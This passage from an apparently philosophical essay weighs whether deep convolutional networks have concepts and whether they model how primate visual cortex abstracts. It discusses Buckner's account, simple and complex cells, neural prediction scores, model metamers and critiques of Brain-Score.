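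This allows some animals to have concepts. He draws on the case of Alex, among others, a parrot trained by Irene Pepperberg. Alex could say whether two objects were the same or different in colour, shape or kind, even if he had never seen them before. The philosophers Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels took this as evidence of a small network of related ideas. To have the idea of red in their sense, an animal needs a contrasting colour and at least two properties of another sort, such as two shapes, that combine with the colours. Lopes's red and green squares and triangles are about the smallest set that meets this requirement.

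Boge calls something in a system a functional concept proxy, relative to a set of tasks, if it plays the same causal roles as a concept would in every task in the set but fails to do so in at least one task outside it. The roles are causal because a concept contributes to what its owner does and says.

Buckner's evidence that networks develop such proxies for themselves includes a 2018 experiment by Bau and colleagues on a network that generates pictures. They found units whose activity matched trees, and the more of these units they set to zero, the fewer trees the pictures contained. Such units play the same role in the network that a concept of trees plays when a person draws a tree.

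Boge does not call these groupings concepts, mainly because concepts can grow. A student starting a course in epigenetics may know only that the word sounds like "genetics", and over the term learn to connect it with proteins, diabetes and antibiotics. Training usually gives a network one objective and a fixed set of connections, which he thinks leaves little room for such growth. He also mentions consciousness but gives it less weight.

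Boge's example of a connection that a concept would not have comes from the same 2018 experiment, in which some units produced greyish-violet smudges in the pictures. Bau and colleagues improved the pictures by switching those units off. Boge argues that a person would never connect the idea of a bed with that of a violet smudge. He suggests that if a network treats beds and smudges as equally meaningful parts of a bedroom, it has probably learned which patterns of pixels go together and has no idea of a bed.

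The smudges on the generated beds may not show that the network associates smudges with beds. They could be faults in how the network draws, like the checkerboard patterns that overlapping filters produce, and it is hard to tell a drawing fault from a mistaken association using generated pictures. Failures of recognition, such as VGG-19's trouble with outline drawings, are better evidence for proxies. Whatever VGG-19 uses to recognise objects stands in for a concept with photographs but hardly at all with line drawings.

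Boge accepts that, under this definition, even an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for a person, though only because an engineer put it there. He thinks deep networks differ because they develop proxies their designers did not plan. These need not correspond to any human concept. A network may succeed on scientific data by using a feature that no scientist has a concept of, leaving researchers with correct predictions they do not understand. Boge calls this the "Actually Smart Hans Problem", reversing the name engineers give to networks that, like the horse Clever Hans, succeed by picking up irrelevant cues.

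Buckner's claim about chairs fits this middle position quite well. His category representations and Boge's proxies are both relative to a range of tasks, and neither has to match a human concept. The main difference is that Boge ties the gap between proxies and concepts to performance, so the gap can close. He expected it to be easier to defend the claim that networks have concepts when they take several kinds of input. On Lopes's view, a network that succeeded at every task by grouping similar cases would still have only approximations to concepts.

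## Networks as models of the visual brain

In the last part of his 2018 paper, Buckner argues that deep convolutional networks model, in outline, the mechanism that mammalian cortex uses to perform transformational abstraction. A network might do this even if it has no concepts. Accurate sorting of photographs cannot establish his claim, because two systems can give the same answers by different means.

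### What a mechanistic explanation requires

Many philosophers of science hold that a mechanistic explanation describes the parts that produce a phenomenon, what those parts do and how they fit together. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) quotes the test for models in neuroscience that David Kaplan and Carl Craver based on this idea. The variables in a model have to correspond to components, activities or organisational features of the real mechanism, and the mathematical dependencies among the variables have to correspond to causal relations among the components. A model that fails the test may still predict very well, just as a tide table can give the right times for high water without including the moon.

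*Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* (2020) lists other things a mechanistic model should specify, including how the mechanism behaves when someone disrupts part of it or gives it abnormal input. Buckner likewise expects a mechanistic model to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

Buckner starts with a simple story that would meet these demands. In it, the filters of a convolutional network correspond to Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells, the pooling units to their complex cells, and the layers to a chain of cortical areas. In his outline, the first area, V1, detects orientation and contrast, V2 lines and borders, V4 angles and colours, and the inferior temporal cortex (IT) shapes and then whole objects. The real chain is less tidy, since *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* reports robust information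 about orientation all the way up to IT in macaques.

### One kind of cell or two

The simple story treats simple and complex cells as two kinds of cell with two kinds of wiring. Researchers usually tell them apart with a pattern of stripes that drifts across the cell's part of the visual field. A simple cell fires in bursts, as each light or dark stripe reaches the right place. A complex cell fires more steadily, because it tolerates changes in the stripes' position. The modulation ratio measures the difference:

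modulation ratio = size of the swing in time with the stripes ÷ average response

Cells with a ratio above 1 count as simple and the rest as complex. Ratios calculated from the firing rates of many cells form two separate peaks. Nicholas Priebe and colleagues (2004) also recorded the voltage inside cells in cats, and the voltage ratios formed only one peak. They attributed the two peaks in firing to the threshold that the voltage has to cross before a cell fires.

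To see how a threshold can do this, suppose every cell's voltage peaks at 10 millivolts above rest, and each cell fires in proportion to how far its voltage exceeds 6 millivolts. The cells differ only in how much their voltage swings around its average.

| Swing (mV) | Average voltage (mV) | Ratio for voltage | Ratio for firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 1.0 | 9.0 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
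| 1.5 | 8.5 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| 2.0 | 8.0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 2.5 | 7.5 | 0.33 | 1.27 |
| 3.0 | 7.0 | 0.43 | 1.41 |
| 3.5 | 6.5 | 0.54 | 1.50 |
| 4.0 | 6.0 | 0.67 | 1.57 |

The ratios for voltage rise in small, fairly even steps. The ratios for firing are sparse around 1, the border between the two classes, and cluster near 1.5. An experimenter who saw only the firing might conclude that there were two kinds of cell.

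Buckner takes the 2004 result to show that the connections form one continuous range, and he concedes that the part of Hubel and Wiesel's account that inspired convolutional networks turned out to be wrong. He may be conceding more than the evidence requires, because Priebe and colleagues measured voltages, from which connections can only be inferred. *Computational components of visual predictive coding circuitry*, a review, says that Hubel and Wiesel's idea has held up. It cites recordings from pairs of cells in cats, in which groups of simple cells directly excited complex cells and the researchers found no direct excitation the other way. *A comprehensive data-driven model of cat primary visual cortex* describes a simulation in which one layer of V1 contains mostly simple cells and another mostly complex ones, yet the ratios for voltage still form a single peak. A single peak is therefore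 compatible with a division of labour between layers.

Some cells in mouse V1 respond like complex cells when the stripes have high contrast and more like simple cells when the contrast is low. *Synaptic Basis for Contrast-Dependent Shifts in Functional Identity in Mouse V1* reports that the change also appears in the voltage inside the cells, which suggests that it comes from activity circulating among cortical cells and not from the firing threshold. A standard convolutional network has no corresponding change, because its pooling units pool at every contrast.

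### Mechanism sketches and generic mechanisms

Buckner offers two replies to the mismatch in wiring, and both depend on what he chooses to explain. He wants to explain how mammals in general separate categories, including which categories are harder to learn, systematic biases, and what a linear readout can recover at each stage of processing. He leaves out the finest details of judgements, as well as judgements about unnatural images, and so also excludes adversarial examples. He compares his account to a theory of grammar, which nobody faults for failing to predict the extra mistakes people make when they are short of oxygen.

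Excluding unnatural images is hard to reconcile with the demand that a model specify what happens under abnormal input. It fits better with the "function-theoretic" explanation that Egan describes in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*. In such an explanation, a theorist identifies the mathematical function that a system computes and shows how computing it amounts to exercising some capacity in the system's normal environment. A network could contribute to this even if none of its units matched any cell. Buckner makes the stronger claim that networks depict a mechanism.

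His first reply is that convolutional networks are "mechanism sketches", a term from Kaplan, Craver and the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini. A sketch describes some parts of a mechanism and leaves others as black boxes. Here the black box contains the connections of simple and complex cells, which modellers could fill in later if a question required it. The claim remains open to correction, because anyone who offers a sketch is committed to the view that it can be completed.

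Buckner prefers his second reply, which borrows the philosopher Catherine Stinson's notion of a "generic mechanism". On this view, a network is a member of the same type of mechanism as the brain, rather than a part-by-part portrayal of it, and scientists learn about the type by studying either one. Modellers narrow down the type by reproducing important patterns in behaviour and respecting biological constraints. In a later paper, *From Implausible Artificial Neurons to Idealized Cognitive Models* (2019), Stinson connects the biological implausibility of artificial neurons with idealisation, which is common in other sciences.

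Buckner chooses the type of model that DiCarlo and colleagues call linear–nonlinear. These models alternate weighted sums, which make a unit selective for a feature, with nonlinear steps, which make it tolerant of variation. *Primate V2 Receptive Fields Derived from Anatomically Identified Large-Scale V1 Inputs* uses a model of this family. Each model V1 cell has four filters for stripes of the same orientation, offset from one another by a quarter of a cycle, and the model sets negative responses to zero. As stripes drift past, each filter's response varies between 0 and 1, but the sum of all four varies only between 1 and about 1.41. A unit that adds the four responses therefore becomes more tolerant to position without taking a maximum.

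Kaplan and Craver's test looks too strict for such a model because it seems to require part-by-part correspondence. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) describes a looser version that Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed in 2024, using a convolutional model of the primate visual pathway as their example. One of their conditions is, roughly, that the mapping between the model and a brain should be no more flexible than the mapping needed to match one animal's brain to another's. This usefully adds to Buckner's reply by giving researchers something to measure.

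### What could count against the generic mechanism

Nearly every artificial neural network, including the shallow ones of the 1980s, alternates weighted sums with nonlinear functions. Knowing that a system belongs to this family therefore doesn't show whether it uses convolution or pooling, and shows little about its depth. Cybenko and Hornik proved that networks in this family can approximate any continuous function from images to responses, so no record of a brain's inputs and outputs could rule out the whole family. Buckner accepts that cortex might not belong to it, but thinks this unlikely.

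The claim becomes testable when it implies an order of events in the brain. If each stage makes categories easier to separate, linear readouts should do better in later areas than in earlier ones. They did in Hong and colleagues' recordings from V4 and IT, and the opposite result would have seriously undermined Buckner's account. If forward connections produce the tolerance, blocking connections within an area or back from later areas should leave most of it in place.

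Some recordings already suggest that the forward steps don't fully explain how cells in the visual cortex respond. Cagnol, Antolík and colleagues (2025), in *Non-linearity of spatial integration varies across layers of primary visual cortex*, recorded the voltage inside 33 complex and 16 simple cells in anaesthetised cats. For each cell, they showed the cat a disc of drifting stripes, a ring of stripes around it, and larger discs that covered both. If a cell adds up its input, its response to the disc plus its response to the ring should equal its response to the two together. This was nearly true of simple cells and of complex cells in the deep layers of V1. In the upper layers, most complex cells responded far less to the two together than the sum predicted. Simulations suggested long-range sideways connections as a possible cause. In the simulated upper layer, only 22 per cent of the excitatory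 input came from the layer that feeds it.

A defender of the generic mechanism can accommodate even this result. A network with loops that runs for five steps computes the same thing as a much deeper network without loops that reuses its weights, and the deeper network is still a linear–nonlinear model. The same reply would work for almost any finding about sideways or backward connections. As with the family of poolers, widening the family of models makes Buckner's account harder to refute but less informative about cortex. A narrower claim would be more informative, namely that cortex gains tolerance mostly in forward steps, stage by stage, and comes to ignore roughly the same differences as a network trained to recognise objects.

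### Predicting the responses of neurons

The best-known evidence for the narrower claim came in 2014, when Yamins, DiCarlo and colleagues compared a deep convolutional network with recordings from macaques. For each recording site, they fitted a weighted sum of the network's units to the responses to some images, then used it to predict the responses to others. The network's top layer predicted 48.5 per cent of the explainable variance in IT, meaning the variation in responses between images that recurs when the images are repeated. The layer below it predicted 51.7 per cent in V4. The researchers had optimised the network to recognise objects, without fitting its layers to the neurons, so the match showed what training for recognition produces.

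These scores relate only indirectly to Buckner's definition of abstraction. The ratio R depends on distances between images, but a fitted weighted sum can stretch some directions of a layer's activity and shrink others. A layer could therefore predict IT well even if its distances between images were quite different from those in IT.

*Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks* (Kieval 2022) explains representational similarity analysis, which directly compares distances between patterns of activity. Researchers show the same images to a brain and a network, make a table for each system of how dissimilar its patterns of activity are for every pair of images, and measure how well the two tables agree. The result depends on choices such as the measure of distance. In one study of human inferior temporal cortex that Kieval discusses, the distinction between faces and bodies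 was clear when the researchers included only the most responsive points in the brain scan, but it had almost vanished at 10,000 points. He concludes that the method can link networks to brain mechanisms, but only through idealised causal patterns that the two share, an idea close to Buckner's generic mechanism.

### Comparing people and networks image by image

A network can match people on average and still find different images difficult. Rajalingham and colleagues (2018) collected more than a million judgements from 1,472 people and five macaques, using 2,400 images and 276 pairs of objects. In each trial, the viewer decided which of two objects an image had shown. The networks predicted which objects people tend to confuse, but not which images of an object people find difficult, and simple changes to the networks did not help.

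Buckner discusses this study in a footnote. He notes that macaques' performance predicted people's performance on individual images better than the networks' did, and that the researchers suspected this was because the networks were trained on still photographs and lacked connections that loop back. He suggests that a related kind of linear–nonlinear model may fit primates better, and he calls convolutional networks the most successful mechanistic model of primate vision so far.

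The macaques' success weakens one of Buckner's reasons for setting fine detail aside. He argues that judgements at the highest resolution would generalise poorly across species, across individuals and even within one person over time. If macaques and people find the same individual images hard, some of the fine detail does generalise between species, and a theory of how primates abstract ought to explain it.

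Feather and colleagues (2023) tested more directly which differences a network ignores. They recorded the activity that a natural image or sound produced at one stage of a network, then adjusted a different input until it produced nearly the same activity at that stage. They call the result a model metamer. People often could not recognize metamers from late stages, even though the network responded to them much as it did to the original. Buckner could set aside Jacobsen and colleagues' pictures because they matched only a network's final scores, but he cannot do the same with metamers, which match the activity of a whole layer.

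Changing the networks made the metamers easier for people to recognise but did not close the gap between networks and people. Other networks also tended to fail on the metamers that people could not recognise, so each network had learned to ignore some differences that its task did not require it to ignore. The recognisability of a network's metamers also had little relation to its score on standard comparisons with brain data. This is probably the most serious evidence in the field against Buckner's account, because he defines abstraction by the variation a format tolerates, and the networks' late layers tolerate a great deal of variation that human vision does not.

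### Prediction without shared features

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, argue that even if a network predicts brain data very well, this does not show that it uses the same features as the brain. In an example they borrow from Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin, a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, although the two work in entirely different ways.

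Their main evidence comes from simulations by Marin Dujmović and colleagues, who added a small patch of pixels to each photograph, in a position that depended on the category. They trained a network on these images, and it learned to classify by the patches. They then used similarity analysis to compare the network with recordings from macaque IT. When they placed the patches so that the distances between them matched the distances between categories in IT, the network agreed with IT as well as networks pre-trained on ordinary photographs did. To see why, suppose cats and dogs are 1 unit apart in IT and trucks are 3 units from both. If the patches for cats and dogs are 1 centimetre apart and the patch for trucks is 3 centimetres from both, a network that registers only the patch's position has the same table of distances as IT.

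Prediction by fitted weighted sums has a similar weakness. In the real world, shape and texture are correlated, so a network that relies on texture may predict the activity of neurons that respond to shape. Bowers and colleagues also cite a finding that networks predict brain responses better when their activity varies in more independent directions, whatever their design or training. The fitting procedure then has more independent signals to combine.

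They also have practical complaints. At the time, the IT part of Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by their resemblance to the brain, relied on five studies with three monkeys in total. Its two V1 tests correlated at only 0.42, and one network scored 0.783 on the first and 0.245 on the second. Untrained networks, which cannot recognise anything, often predicted brain data fairly well. When Yaoda Xu and Maryam Vaziri-Pashkam used new images and a more powerful brain-scanning design, they did not find that late layers matched late visual areas best.

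For behaviour, Bowers and colleagues favour a stricter measure, which asks whether two observers make errors on the same images more often than chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement by chance)

On images reduced to their edges, the top ten networks on Brain-Score reached a κ of 0.17 with people. If a person and a network were each right 80 per cent of the time, that κ would mean they were both right or both wrong on about 73 per cent of images, compared with 68 per cent by chance.

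They conclude that researchers should test networks with controlled experiments, which change one property of an image at a time, and compare the networks with theories from psychology. Irving Biederman's theory, for example, holds that people recognise an object from an arrangement of simple volumes. It explains many experimental results but cannot take a photograph as input, so rankings such as Brain-Score leave it out. Millière also recommends comparing people and networks through hypothesis-driven experiments with proper controls.

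The journal published replies alongside the article. DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues objected that the critics offered no better model and favoured separate explanations for separate phenomena, and proposed adding more experiments to the public rankings instead. Tal Golan and colleagues pointed out that networks, unlike psychological theories, perform visual tasks and make predictions for any image, and that such a research programme advances through the failures of particular networks. Felix Wichmann, Simon Kornblith and Robert Geirhos thought the critics were too gloomy and some enthusiasts too excited, and that a good model should both predict and explain.

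The replies make a good case for continuing to build networks, which is compatible with Bowers and colleagues' demand for controlled experiments. They do less to justify inferring a shared mechanism from successful prediction. The patch simulation shows that a high score can come from the wrong feature, so a score alone cannot support the claim that cortex and network abstract in the same way. But this doesn't show that all high scores arise this way. Yamins and colleagues' images placed objects at random positions and sizes on unrelated backgrounds, which removes some of the most obvious shortcuts.

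### Better recognition and resemblance to the brain

In the 2014 work, networks that recognised objects better also predicted IT better, so researchers had reason to expect that progress in engineering would bring models closer to the brain. Studies published in 2025 suggest that this trend has at least partly stopped. Abdülkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions, varying their size and the amount of data. As networks grew larger, their behaviour kept becoming more like people's, but their match to neural responses levelled off. Drew Linsley, Thomas Serre and colleagues found in three sets of tests that resemblance to primates was levelling off, and in some cases declining, as networks reached or passed human accuracy. They suggest that the most accurate networks may use visual strategies that primates do not.

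Networks' similarity to the brain levels off as their recognition accuracy improves, which limits one argument for Buckner's account. It does not refute the account, because Buckner never claimed that the best recogniser would be the best model of the brain. But if learning to recognise objects were enough to lead any learner to the brain's way of abstracting, further gains in accuracy should keep making networks more like the brain. The levelling off suggests that the brain's way is one of several solutions, and that something other than accuracy, such as the images an animal sees or the recurrent connections in its cortex, determines which one it reaches.
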